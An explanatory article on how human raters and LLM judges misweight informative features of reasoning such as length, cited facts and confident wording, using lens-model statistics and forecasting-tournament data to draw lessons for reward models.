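# How evaluators misweight informative features when judging the quality of reasoning, and what follows for reward models

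## Judging reasoning when the answer cannot yet be checked

People often have to judge a piece of reasoning before anyone can check its conclusion. For example, an intelligence chief may read an analyst's memo about an election that is still months away, or a company that trains language models may have to choose which of two answers to reward on a question with no answer key. They then rely on features of the text, such as its length, the facts it cites and how sure the writer sounds. Some of these features correlate with being right, and readers often know which ones. But a reader who picks out the right features can still misweight them, by giving one far too much weight and another almost none. Misweighting now affects AI systems too, because ratings of this kind help train them.

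Suppose a parliament has to pass its budget by 31 March, and two forecasters explain how likely they think that is. (Both texts are invented.) The first writes:

> The finance ministry published the draft on 14 January, and the budget committee approved it on 20 February by 19 votes to 12. The governing coalition holds 161 of the 300 seats. The smaller coalition party got the pension increase it had asked for, and its leader told reporters on 3 March that the talks were over. The opposition has proposed 240 amendments, but the speaker has limited debate to four days. The budget will pass on time.

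The second writes:

> Parliament met this deadline in eight of the last twelve years. I see nothing unusual this time, so about 65%.

The first text is several times longer than the second, and a reader could check nearly every sentence in it. It ends with an unhedged prediction that something "will" happen. The second gives a base rate (the share of similar past cases that had a given outcome) and a hedged probability. Which deserves the higher score?

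Waiting until 31 March helps less than one might expect. Forecasting tournaments commonly use the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. If we take the first forecaster's "will" to mean 97% and the budget passes, the first forecast scores 0.0009 and the second 0.12. But if the true chance was two in three, forecasts like the first would average 0.31 over many such questions and forecasts like the second 0.22, so the first forecaster would be clearly worse and would still score better two times in three.

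The true chance may have been higher, though, because a majority and a finished negotiation are evidence that might justify 97%. The two texts alone can't settle this, but a large collection of rationales with known outcomes could, because it would show whether length, facts or flat certainty went along with better forecasts. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used such a collection from a forecasting tournament and found that human raters were "broadly directionally correct" about the features but did not weight them in proportion to accuracy.

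### The basic terms

An evaluator is a person or model that scores or ranks pieces of reasoning, such as a colleague who grades the two budget forecasts from 1 to 5. A rationale, such as either text above, is the written explanation that comes with a forecast, an answer or a decision. A feature is any property of a text that an evaluator can respond to, such as the "will" at the end of the first text.

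The criterion is what an evaluation should track. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* gives the example of a study by Einhorn, in which physicians looked at biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease and estimated how long each patient would live. The criterion was the number of months the patient actually survived.

Two further terms, validity and weight, go back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik. Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber (2026), in *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained*, illustrate his ideas with a tourist in Manhattan who guesses the heights of skyscrapers from features such as the number of floors and the height of nearby buildings. A feature's validity is how strongly it predicts the criterion, here the skyscraper's height. The number of floors has high validity because taller buildings nearly always have more floors.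 An evaluator's weight on a feature is how much the score changes with that feature while the other features stay the same. The tourist's weight on floors is how many metres they add to their guess for each extra floor, given the same neighbouring buildings. Psychologists call the feature a "cue", its validity "ecological validity", and the evaluator's weight "cue utilization".

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score or compare texts. The prompt might, for example, contain both budget forecasts and a grading rubric. Developers train a reward model on preferences or ratings so that it outputs a score, then use it to train other models or select among their outputs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard method, in which developers fit the reward model to many pairs of answers, each with one chosen and one rejected.

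### Correlation and regression weight

The simplest measure of both validity and weight is a correlation. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line when plotted against each other. At 1, you can predict one quantity exactly from the other. At 0, a straight line doesn't help you predict one from the other, and below 0, one tends to fall as the other rises. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for, which is 4% for a correlation of 0.2.

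The trouble with correlations is that features travel together. Long rationales tend to contain more facts, so if facts go with accuracy, length will seem to as well. Regression deals with this by finding the combination of features that best predicts an outcome when all of them enter at once. In a standardised regression, every quantity is measured in standard deviations (roughly, its typical distance from the average), which puts word counts and fact counts on one scale. A standardised weight of 0.3 means that the prediction rises by 0.3 standard deviations when the feature rises by one and the other features don't move. With only two features, the weight of feature 1 is

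$$\beta_1 = \frac{r_{1y} - r_{12}\,r_{2y}}{1 - r_{12}^2}$$

where $r_{1y}$ and $r_{2y}$ are the correlations of the two features with the outcome and $r_{12}$ is their correlation with each other.

Take some invented numbers. The number of facts and the length of a rationale correlate at 0.6.

| Feature | Correlation with accuracy | Weight for predicting accuracy | Correlation with ratings | Weight in ratings |
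|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of facts | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.375 |
| Length | 0.12 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.375 |

Length has a small positive correlation with accuracy, but only because longer texts contain more facts. Adding words without facts should not change accuracy. The raters' mistake is to give length and facts equal weight. The fact that 0.375 is larger than 0.20 is not itself a mistake, because ratings are usually easier to predict than real events, and that alone can make all the weights in a model of ratings larger.

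Such a weight describes how scores vary with features, not necessarily how the evaluator arrives at them. Scholten and colleagues recount an old objection from Gerd Gigerenzer and Elke Kurz, who doubted that people carefully weigh and add up every available cue. A regression will still assign weights to features when the evaluator stops at the first informative one.

### Missing a feature, misreading it, misweighting it

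An evaluator can misjudge an informative feature by missing it, by adjusting the score in the wrong direction, or by adjusting it in the right direction but by the wrong amount. The last error is the hardest to spot because the evaluator can still give a sensible reason for every score.

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, distinguish failing to notice a feature from failing to use it. They gave 13 language models scenarios in which two sources with track records contradict each other. In separate requests, they asked which source had the better record and which source's claim the model would back. They then swapped the two records and measured how many percentage points the choices shifted.

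InternVL3.5-8B largely missed the feature: it identified the better source only 48.8% of the time, and the exchange shifted its choices by 4.7 points. Qwen3.8-27B identified the better source 99.5% of the time, yet the exchange shifted its choices by 0.0 points. GPT-6 Sol identified it 100% of the time, and its choices shifted by 100 points. Zhang and colleagues define no correct answer for these choices, but if two sources differ only in their record, anyone who wants to be right should back the better one. Qwen3.8-27B's lack of any measured shift therefore looks like a mistake, and an extreme case of underweighting. Its choices alone would hardly distinguish it from InternVL3.5-8B, even though only InternVL3.5-8B had trouble identifying the better source.

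*Represented but misread* (2026) provides related evidence from inside language models. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal representations as input, to predict the authorship of short chat messages. The probes weighted the features of the text in line with their validity. This was expected because the probes were trained on the true answers, and as the researchers point out, it shows only that the models represent the features. A model could still use them poorly when it answers.

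An older study shows the other failures in people. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) asked 4,600 participants whether self-descriptions from job, dating and hospitality profiles were written by a person or a language model. In the main experiments, participants were right 50 to 52% of the time, which is close to chance. Grammatical mistakes are the clearest case of participants weighting a feature in the wrong direction. Participants were 5% more likely to attribute a text with mistakes to AI, but such texts were 15% less likely to come from AI.

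Participants correctly treated nonsensical and repetitive content as signs of AI-generated text. Nonsensical content made them 10.5% more likely to say "AI", while the text was 23% more likely to be AI-generated. For repetitive content, the figures were 8% and 47%. Noise in the answers may explain some of the gap, since it would shrink every figure for participants' judgments. But it should not change the order of those figures, and participants gave repetition less influence than nonsense even though it was about twice as informative.

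When the researchers asked a separate group only whether texts were repetitive, nonsensical or ungrammatical, these readers did notice repetition, so the trouble was not an inability to see it. A simple rule that called a text AI-written if at least one in three of these readers marked it as nonsensical or repetitive was right 58.8% of the time. That is still modest, and the texts came from models that are now several generations old. The gap between what people could report about a text and how they used that information when judging it still carries over.

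Jakesch and colleagues also found that participants relied on uninformative features. First-person speech and talk of family made a text seem human, although neither was significantly associated with who wrote it. This resembles misweighting, since any weight on a useless feature is too much, but an evaluator can fix it by dropping the feature. Repetition is one of the better clues, so an evaluator needs to keep it and change its weight. Language models can also rely on useless features. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, changing the order of presentation shifted the choices of Qwen3.5-27B by 43.7 points, while exchanging the sources' track records shifted them by 0.7.

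### Where ratings become the training signal

For some tasks, a program can check a model's output by running code against tests or comparing a number with the answer key, so developers can reward the model for being right. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of grading rubrics, places the vast majority of real-world tasks outside this group. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that a reward model or an LLM judge supplies the supervision when nobody can check quality directly. The weight it gives each feature then influences what the trained model learns to write.

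*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open language model, describes using rule-based checkers for logic and code. For tasks without such a check, the developers used a reward model that compares each response with a fixed reference response. They also penalized length and gave zero reward to responses with overconfident claims or fabricated citations. These rules can be read as manual corrections to how the reward model weighs features. Presumably the developers did not expect it to treat length and confidence properly on its own.

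*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that the preference data used to train reward models are judgments people make under instructions and time pressure, and that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. A reward model fitted to such preferences can repeat the error on every answer it scores.

### Which criterion?

Whether an evaluator gives a feature the wrong weight depends on the criterion, and "quality of reasoning" can mean that the conclusion tends to be accurate, that the steps are correct, or that the text is useful to its readers.

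Even in mathematics, a solution can reach the correct answer through incorrect steps. In *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) sort the standards that researchers apply to a model's written reasoning into four. Groundedness is whether a step fits the information given, and validity is whether it is free of errors (the logical sense of the word, unrelated to the validity of a feature). Coherence is whether earlier steps supply what the present one needs. A solution that adds 42 to 16 without explaining where the 42 came from is incoherent, even if the 42 turns out to be right. Utility is whether the step helps to reach the correct answer, not whether it is useful to a reader. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a benchmark on which up to 51.8% of the correct-answer solutions to olympiad-level problems contained invalid reasoning. Whether an evaluator should mark those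 solutions down depends on whether the criterion is correct steps or correct answers.

People who compare rationales seem to mix standards. In *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025) scored answers to mathematical and reasoning questions on twelve attributes, then fitted a model to find which attributes best predicted human preferences. Correctness and plausibility, which they define as whether a rationale "sounds right", true or not, both ranked near the top. The ranking is rough, because the two surely overlap and the attribute scores came mostly from language models. Still, if plausibility moves preferences beyond what correctness explains, that is a fault in someone grading homework but not in someone picking the explanation most likely to convince a jury.

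The forecasting raters were not necessarily wrong, because they saw the rationale without the probability and were asked how useful it was, not how accurate the forecast would be. Karvetski and colleagues also analysed a second dataset, in which raters judged how helpful a rationale was for updating their own forecasts. Those ratings tracked the accuracy of individual forecasts better, though the forecasters and questions were also different.

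The objection holds as long as the ratings are used for the purpose the raters had in mind. Someone who knows nothing about the budget will learn more from the first forecaster than from the second, and a rater who values that may be right to reward length and facts. But if an editor uses the same rating to decide which forecast to believe, or a developer uses it to train a model to forecast, the criterion is accuracy, whatever question the raters thought they were answering.

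## How to measure whether an evaluator gives a feature the right weight

Suppose an analyst has several hundred forecasting rationales, the score that raters gave each one, and a record of how accurate each forecast was. The analyst measures the features of each rationale and uses them in two regressions, one to predict accuracy and one to predict the raters' scores. Comparing the two sets of weights reveals misweighting, as it did in the invented table of facts and length.

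Psychologists call this set-up the lens model. In the usual diagram, lines spread out from the criterion to the features and converge again on the judgment, as light does in a lens. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, reviewed five decades of such studies. They write the two regressions as

$$Y_e = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \beta_{e,j} X_j + \varepsilon_e \qquad\qquad Y_s = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \beta_{s,j} X_j + \varepsilon_s$$

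where $Y_e$ is the criterion (e for environment), $Y_s$ is the evaluator's score (s for subject) and $X_1$ to $X_k$ are the features. The $\beta$s are the weights, and the error terms $\varepsilon$ hold whatever the features fail to predict.

### The lens model equation

With two or three features, one can compare the weights by eye. With thirty, it helps to have a single figure for how well they match. The lens model equation, in the form that the psychologist Ledyard Tucker gave it in 1964, provides one:

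$$r_a = G\,R_s\,R_e + C\sqrt{(1-R_s^2)(1-R_e^2)}$$

- $r_a$, achievement, is the correlation between the evaluator's scores and the criterion.
- $R_e$, predictability, is the correlation between the criterion and the best linear prediction of it from the features. If it is low, nobody can get far by adding up these features.
- $R_s$, consistency, is the correlation between the evaluator's scores and the best linear prediction of those scores. An evaluator who applied fixed weights and never wavered would have an $R_s$ of 1.
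- $G$, the matching index, is the correlation between the two predictions. It is 1 if the evaluator's weights are proportional to the best weights, and this is the term that measures misweighting.
- $C$ is the correlation between the two error terms. It is positive if the evaluator picks up something about the criterion that a weighted sum of the features misses.

The equation is an identity, so it holds whether or not anyone judges by adding up features. To derive it, we standardise the scores and the criterion and split each into its prediction and its error. Least-squares regression leaves errors that are uncorrelated with every feature, and therefore with both predictions. The correlation between scores and criterion is then the covariance of the predictions plus the covariance of the errors. The predictions have standard deviations $R_e$ and $R_s$, so their covariance is $G R_e R_s$.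 The errors have standard deviations $\sqrt{1-R_e^2}$ and $\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$, and their covariance is the other term.

Doubling all of the evaluator's weights leaves $G$ unchanged. This fits the definition of misweighting, which concerns their relative sizes. The equation also can't detect an evaluator who marks every text two points too high.

### An example with two features

Take two features of a rationale: the number of facts, F, and specificity, S, meaning how closely its claims bear on the exact question. Both are standardised, and they correlate at 0.6. Suppose that accuracy depends only on S, with a weight of 0.3, and that the rest is luck. (The numbers are invented, and this time facts are the feature that deserves no weight.)

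F then has a correlation of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 with accuracy, but only through S. In a regression on both features, F's weight is (0.18 − 0.6 × 0.3) / (1 − 0.36) = 0.

Now let an evaluator score by F alone. The scores follow F exactly, so $R_s$ is 1 and the term with $C$ vanishes. The best prediction of accuracy is 0.3 × S, so $R_e$ is 0.3. One prediction is proportional to F and the other to S, so $G$ is the correlation between F and S:

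$$r_a = 0.6 \times 0.3 \times 1 = 0.18$$

An evaluator who scored by S alone would have reached an achievement of 0.30. If the F-only evaluator is also inconsistent, with an $R_s$ of 0.8 and purely random errors, achievement falls to 0.14. Nobody could tell from that figure alone how much of the low achievement came from wrong weights, inconsistency or a task that is hard for everyone.

### Typical values

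Karelaia and Hogarth collected 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers, such as forecasting hail, diagnosing pneumonia and picking life insurance salesmen. (The published article, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers a slightly different set of 249 tasks from 86 papers.) Many of the tasks let participants learn over repeated trials. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* excluded studies of this kind, on the grounds that professionals rarely get good feedback, and analysed 49 tasks from 31 studies. It also tried to correct for measurement error and other flaws in the original studies.

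| | Karelaia and Hogarth, all tasks | Same, tasks without learning | 31 studies, uncorrected | 31 studies, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement, $r_a$ | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Matching, $G$ | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Consistency, $R_s$ | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Predictability, $R_e$ | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

The two reviews' figures without learning roughly agree. They are also the better guide to people who rate rationales, because these raters seldom find out which forecasts came true.

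The average $G$ of 0.81 across all tasks is high largely because it includes simple experiments. $G$ was 0.88 with two or three features and 0.71 with more than three, and a paragraph of reasoning has far more than three. $G$ was also lower when the features were correlated, even after Karelaia and Hogarth controlled for the number of features. Experts had a lower $G$ than novices (0.68 against 0.83), but that difference disappeared once Karelaia and Hogarth accounted for the tasks that experts had faced.

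The corrected figures need some caution. A physician who rates the same slide differently on two days adds noise, which lowers the correlations in a study. The correction scales them back up using estimates of reliability, some of which the researchers had to assume. But random noise in ratings or outcomes should mostly lower $R_s$ and $R_e$, and it lowers $G$ only in small samples, where it makes the weights hard to estimate. The corrected averages multiply to 0.77 × 0.81 × 0.85 = 0.53, which is more than the corrected achievement of 0.45. Averages don't have to satisfy the equation exactly, but a gap that large suggests that the correction adjusts for some of the noise twice. For tasks without learning, a typical $G$ between 0.63 and 0.77 seems a fair guess.

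$G$ is a lenient measure of weighting. In the F and S example, an evaluator who gives facts twice the weight of specificity puts two thirds of the total weight on a feature that deserves none, yet still has a $G$ of 0.81, the average across all of Karelaia and Hogarth's tasks.

### Why wrong weights often cost little

The leniency comes from the correlation between the features. The table gives $G$ for four ways of weighting F and S when only S matters. For a perfectly consistent evaluator, achievement is 0.3 times $G$.

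| Evaluator's weighting | F and S correlate at 0.6 | Uncorrelated | Correlate at −0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0.60 | 0.00 | −0.60 |
| 2F + S | 0.81 | 0.45 | −0.12 |
| F + S | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| S only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When texts that are high on one feature are usually high on the other, it matters less which feature the evaluator rewards. An evaluator that weights them equally then reaches 89% of the attainable achievement. The same mistake lowers achievement much more when the features are negatively correlated.

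*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes the search for good weights as having a "flat maximum", because predictions hardly change as the weights move away from the best ones. Even if two features X and Y are uncorrelated, the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80, and if the features correlate at 0.6, the sums correlate at 0.95. However, higher values of each feature must predict higher values of the outcome, and the features must not be negatively correlated.

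Equal weights can even beat weights from a regression. Dawes reports an attempt to use a test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of each student's college to predict how professors at the University of Oregon would later rate 111 graduate students. Regression weights gave a correlation of 0.38 when tested on students who had not been used to fit them. Adding up the three standardised features gave 0.48. With few cases, a regression fits its weights partly to chance patterns in the sample, which equal weights avoid because they aren't fitted to it. Dawes advises having 15 or 20 cases per feature before trusting regression weights over equal ones, which would mean 900 to 1,200 texts for a study of sixty features of reasoning.

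*On heuristic and linear models of judgment* (Hogarth and Karelaia, 2006) describes a simulation in which equal and unequal weights also did about equally well when the features were positively correlated. But in the paper's own analysis, five decision rules, including equal weights and a rule that uses a single feature, chose differently in 8 to 30% of cases. In the F and S example, if the features are normally distributed, equal weights ($G$ = 0.89) order about one pair of texts in seven differently from the best weights. At a $G$ of 0.81, it is one pair in five. These differences matter if the evaluator's job is to choose between two texts, as in most preference data for reward models.

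Bad weighting can also make an overall judgment almost useless. In Einhorn's study of Hodgkin's disease, physicians coded nine features of each biopsy slide and then rated the overall severity of the disease. According to Dawes, the overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features the physicians had coded did predict survival. The physicians had identified informative features but combined them badly, which Dawes thinks is how experts generally fail.

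### When a model of the judge beats the judge

A linear regression fitted to an evaluator's past scores can be used in place of the evaluator. Psychologists call this "bootstrapping" (statisticians use the word for something else). The model usually predicts the criterion better than the evaluator does, even though it is a crude copy of the evaluator and is built without any information about the criterion.

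The lens model equation shows why a model of the judge can predict the criterion better than the judge does. The model applies the judge's weights with perfect consistency, so its correlation with the criterion is $G R_e$. The judge's correlation is $G R_e$ multiplied by $R_s$, plus whatever the $C$ term adds. The model therefore loses the judge's extra insight, but it also removes the judge's inconsistency, which tends to be large. Across Karelaia and Hogarth's tasks, the models' correlations would have averaged 0.64, compared with 0.55 for the judges.

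Dawes lists five comparisons that also include random weights. Each task used 10,000 random draws, with only the direction of each feature set correctly in advance. The figures are correlations with the criterion.

| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians telling psychosis from neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
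| Illinois students predicting others' grades | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Oregon students predicting the same grades | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Admissions committee predicting faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Participants estimating values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

(The admissions committee's own figure covers only 23 of the 111 students.)

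The models of the judges were more accurate than the judges themselves in all five tasks. But random weights did better than the models in three of those tasks and about as well in a fourth, so the judges' choice of weights can't explain the models' success. The models succeed because they apply their weights consistently and count each feature in the right direction. A model of a judge also reproduces all of the judge's weighting errors and applies them consistently. Reward models are in effect models of their raters, so the same concern applies to them.

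*A Critical Meta-Analysis* reports that models of judges outperform the judges themselves by 0.07 before its corrections and 0.23 after them. The larger figure, however, subtracts the judges' uncorrected achievement (0.39) from the models' corrected achievement (0.62). Using corrected figures for both gives a gain of 0.17, which still depends on the corrected $G$.

The model doesn't always beat the judge. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) compiles tasks including the Illinois grade predictions, where the gain was 0.17, and one in which students estimated people's IQ from Rorschach inkblot results, where it was −0.19. The second figure is uncertain because that task had 30 profiles and ten features, far short of Dawes's 15 cases per feature. According to the equation, a judge can beat the model only through $C$. With Karelaia and Hogarth's average values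 for the other terms, $C$ would have to exceed about 0.35, but the average was only 0.05.

The required $C$ is much lower when the criterion is hard to predict. If $R_e$ is 0.3, $R_s$ is 0.7 and $G$ is 0.8, a $C$ of 0.11 is enough. The features then leave most of the variation in the criterion unexplained, so a little insight into that variation helps a lot. An evaluator who spots a fatal gap in an argument, one that no feature captures, could easily be more useful than a model that uses only the features.

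### Comparing the weights themselves

Researchers can also compare the two sets of weights directly. In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) did this with language models, using 1,000 decisions of the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial. They described each case by 45 yes-or-no features, then fitted one regression to the court's decisions and one to each model's. They compared the weights using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of weights are proportional, 0 if they are orthogonal and −1 if they are exactly opposed.

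Across the ten models, the similarity between a model's weights and the court's ranged from −0.21 (GPT-5.4-nano) to 0.84 (GPT-5.4-mini). Models with more similar weights also tended to reach the court's verdicts more often, with a correlation of 0.85 between similarity and accuracy across models and prompts. GPT-5.4-mini had also coded the features, which may have inflated its similarity score.

Cosine similarity is stricter than $G$ because it ignores correlations between features. For standardised features in a linear regression, it equals what $G$ would be if the features were uncorrelated, which is the value in the middle column of the F and S table. The evaluator who scores by facts alone has a $G$ of 0.6 and a cosine similarity of 0. $G$ measures how much the wrong weights reduce the evaluator's accuracy on texts like those in the sample, while cosine similarity measures how wrong the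 weights themselves are.

Neither figure measures whether the target is worth matching. Weller and Barkett repeated the exercise with historical German credit decisions and found that the lender had given noticeable weight to applicants' sex, marital status and foreign-worker status. A model that matched those weights perfectly would copy any discrimination they contained.

### Where the measurements can mislead

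When features are correlated, wrong weights do less harm, but the right weights are harder to estimate. With 100 rationales in the F and S example, the 95% margin of error on each weight in the accuracy regression is about ±0.24, so the estimated weights for facts and specificity could easily be equal. If the two features correlated at 0.9, the margin would be ±0.44, and facts might well get the larger estimated weight. More texts help, and so does ridge regression, which Weller and Barkett used. It pulls unstable weights towards zero, which makes them steadier but adds some bias. Claims about a group of related features ("raters overweight signs of effort") are usually safer than claims about one of them.

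Noisy outcomes limit how high achievement can be. Suppose luck played a larger part in the example, and $R_e$ fell from 0.3 to 0.1. The F-only evaluator's achievement would drop from 0.18 to 0.06, even though the evaluator judged the same way and $G$ was still 0.6. A weak correlation between ratings and accuracy is therefore poor evidence of bad weighting by itself. Ratings from forecasting tournaments have this problem, since a good forecast of a single event often scores worse than a bad one. Averaging each forecaster's accuracy over many questions raises the limit.

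Unmeasured features cause a subtler problem. Suppose the analyst counted facts but never measured specificity, and the evaluator scores by specificity alone, which is ideal. The analyst's regressions contain only one feature, so $G$ is automatically 1. It would also be 1 for an evaluator who scores by facts alone, so the analyst can't use $G$ to tell the best evaluator from a poor one. The difference appears in $R_s$ and $C$ instead. The ideal evaluator has an $R_s$ of only 0.6, which looks like inconsistency, and a $C$ of 0.24, which accounts for 0.19 of the 0.30 achievement.

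Karelaia and Hogarth's data show signs of this. $C$ averaged 0.03 when experimenters gave participants the feature values and 0.13 when participants had to work them out themselves, as anyone reading a rationale must. If an evaluator consistently rewards an unmeasured feature unrelated to accuracy, such as a friendly tone, $C$ stays near zero and only $R_s$ falls. Having the evaluator score the same texts twice can distinguish this consistent preference from inconsistent scoring.

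The same example shows why regression weights are not causal effects. When specificity is unmeasured, the ratings regression gives facts a weight of 0.6, although the evaluator ignores them. Adding ten facts to a text would not change its score. To find out what affects an evaluator's scores, a researcher can make a counterfactual pair, two versions of a text that differ, as far as possible, in only one feature, and compare their scores.

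Such an edit can't test how facts relate to accuracy, because adding facts to a finished rationale doesn't change the probability the forecaster has already stated. Facts are valid only as a predictor of accuracy, and only for texts written under similar conditions. Once writers learn that facts raise their scores, they can add facts without being more specific. If they do, the correlation of 0.6 between the two features would shrink, and so would the F-only evaluator's 0.18.

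## What raters rewarded and what predicted accuracy in forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments can supply the many rationales, ratings of them and known outcomes that an analyst needs to compare an evaluator's weights with the best ones. Karvetski and colleagues took most of their data from the Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) tournament, which the US intelligence research agency IARPA sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Participants put probabilities on geopolitical events and could explain each forecast in writing. On 20 December 2013, for example, one participant gave a 2% chance that six-party talks with North Korea would resume before 1 January. The two-sentence rationale was that time was running out and that Kim had not signalled any willingness to discuss nuclear weapons.

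The researchers kept each forecaster's first rationale on each yes-or-no question if it had at least ten words. The 55,463 rationales they kept, out of 424,764, had a median length of 35 words. Many of the rest were stock phrases such as "Affirming prior forecast", which appears more than 37,000 times.

### Accuracy relative to the crowd

Some questions are easy, and anyone who answers only those will have good Brier scores. Karvetski and colleagues therefore compared each forecast with a "local crowd", the median of the 11 forecasts that other people had most recently made on the same question:

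$$BS_{\text{diff}} = BS_{\text{crowd}} - BS_{\text{forecaster}}$$

A positive difference means the forecaster did better than the crowd. When the crowd is at 70% and a forecaster says 90%, the difference is 0.08 if the event happens (0.09 − 0.01) and −0.32 if it doesn't (0.49 − 0.81). In the tournament, 43% of forecasts beat the local crowd, 48% did worse and the rest tied. The average difference was −0.04.

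This is forecast-level accuracy, and much of it is luck. To measure forecaster-level accuracy, the researchers compared each person with everyone else who had answered the same question, then averaged the results over at least ten questions in a season. Averaging cancels out much of the luck, so correlations with forecaster-level accuracy tend to be much higher. Forecaster-level accuracy also reflects how well people updated their forecasts, while forecast-level accuracy covers only the initial forecast.

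### Sixty patterns of reasoning

The features were Explanation Quality Markers (EQMs), sixty reasoning patterns that Karvetski and colleagues drew from research on judgment and from good forecasting practice. Before they scored the full sample, they wrote down whether they expected each pattern to go with better forecasts, worse forecasts or neither. These are the ones that matter most for the comparison with human raters:

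- Fact Based: most of the rationale consists of statements with verifiable details, data or sources. (Expected to go with better forecasts.)
- Extreme Confidence: the writer states that something "will" or "will not" happen, or that it is nearly certain. (Worse.)
- Inevitable or Impossible: the writer presents the outcome as inevitable or impossible. (Neither, because such language can reflect justified confidence or overstatement.)
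- Confirmation Bias: the writer favours one outcome and offers evidence for it without looking for evidence for others. (Worse.)
- Forecast and Rationale Align: the probability fits the text, both in which outcome it favours and in how uncertain it is. (Better.)

GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI language model, scored each rationale on all sixty patterns in a single prompt, using 0 for no evidence of a pattern, 1 for some and 2 for clear evidence. The prompt also included the question, the rules for settling it and the forecaster's probability. The scoring cost about $400. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated it, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.65, so the scores are informative but fairly noisy.

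The researchers dropped the ten patterns that appeared in fewer than 1% of rationales. They combined the other fifty into one score with a lasso, a regression that shrinks all weights towards zero and sets the weakest to exactly zero. To avoid giving weight to chance correlations, they fitted the lasso on some of the questions and scored the rationales on the others.

### What predicted accuracy

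The composite correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of individual forecasts and at 0.51 with the accuracy of individual forecasters. A composite built the same way from older text-analysis tools, many of which count particular kinds of words, correlated at 0.06 and 0.39.

Of the 23 patterns that clearly correlated with forecast-level accuracy (p < 0.001), 21 did so in the predicted direction. Rationales that showed gut feeling, oversimplification, confirmation bias or extreme confidence tended to accompany worse forecasts. Those that used facts and concrete reasoning, or considered the time left before the deadline as the North Korea forecaster did, tended to accompany better ones. All of these correlations were small. The most common patterns were not necessarily the most informative. Among the rationales, 77% named a cause that would drive the outcome, but only 19% used past cases or statistics.

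The composite was much better at identifying bad forecasts than good ones. Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by composite score. Average accuracy rose from −0.13 in the lowest group to −0.04 in the third, then changed little, gaining 0.01 across the middle three groups and 0.02 across the top three. This suggests that evaluators of single forecasts benefit more from recognising signs of weak reasoning than from recognising excellence.

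Length was almost unrelated to the accuracy of a single forecast, with a correlation below 0.01 in absolute value. The researchers measured length mainly as the square root of the word count, so that going from 10 to 40 words counts as much as going from 40 to 90. At the forecaster level, the correlation was 0.24, so people who usually write at length tend to be somewhat better forecasters. That seems to be because of what they write, since the weight on word count was slightly negative at both levels in a regression that also included the fifty patterns.

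### What the raters rewarded

In the tournament's last season, participants on another platform read some of the rationales as "tips" and rated their usefulness from 1 to 5. The writers had chosen which of their comments might be useful to others (Schwartz, Rouhizadeh and colleagues, 2017, *Assessing Objective Recommendation Quality through Political Forecasting*). The raters had already forecast on the same questions, and they saw the text but not the probability.

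The scale measured use of a checklist called CHAMPS KNOW, which the tournament team used to train forecasters. A 1 meant the writer had not used the checklist, and a 5 meant the writer had integrated it very well. The checklist includes comparison with similar past cases, the search for good information, statistical models, the main political players and their incentives, other perspectives, and unlikely events that could upset a forecast.

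Karvetski and colleagues analysed 58,104 ratings of 5,190 rationales, about 11 per rationale. The rationales averaged 133 words, compared with 60 in the main sample, but the accompanying forecasts were no more accurate (−0.06 against −0.04). The writers, too, may have thought their longer comments were the useful ones.

For a fair comparison with the raters, the researchers refitted the composite on the first three seasons and applied it to the fourth.

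| Correlation with accuracy | Average human rating | EQM composite |
|---|---|---|
| Single forecasts (5,190) | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Forecasters (141) | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The gap for single forecasts is large and statistically significant. The gap for forecasters could be due to chance (p = 0.097), though it became significant when the researchers included forecasters with fewer rated rationales.

Like the composite, the ratings were most useful at the low end. Accuracy rose from −0.10 in the lowest ninth of ratings to −0.05 in the third ninth, but within the middle and top thirds there was no sign that a higher rating meant a better forecast. The ratings would therefore help a little in discarding the worst rationales, but would be no better than chance for choosing between a good rationale and a very good one.

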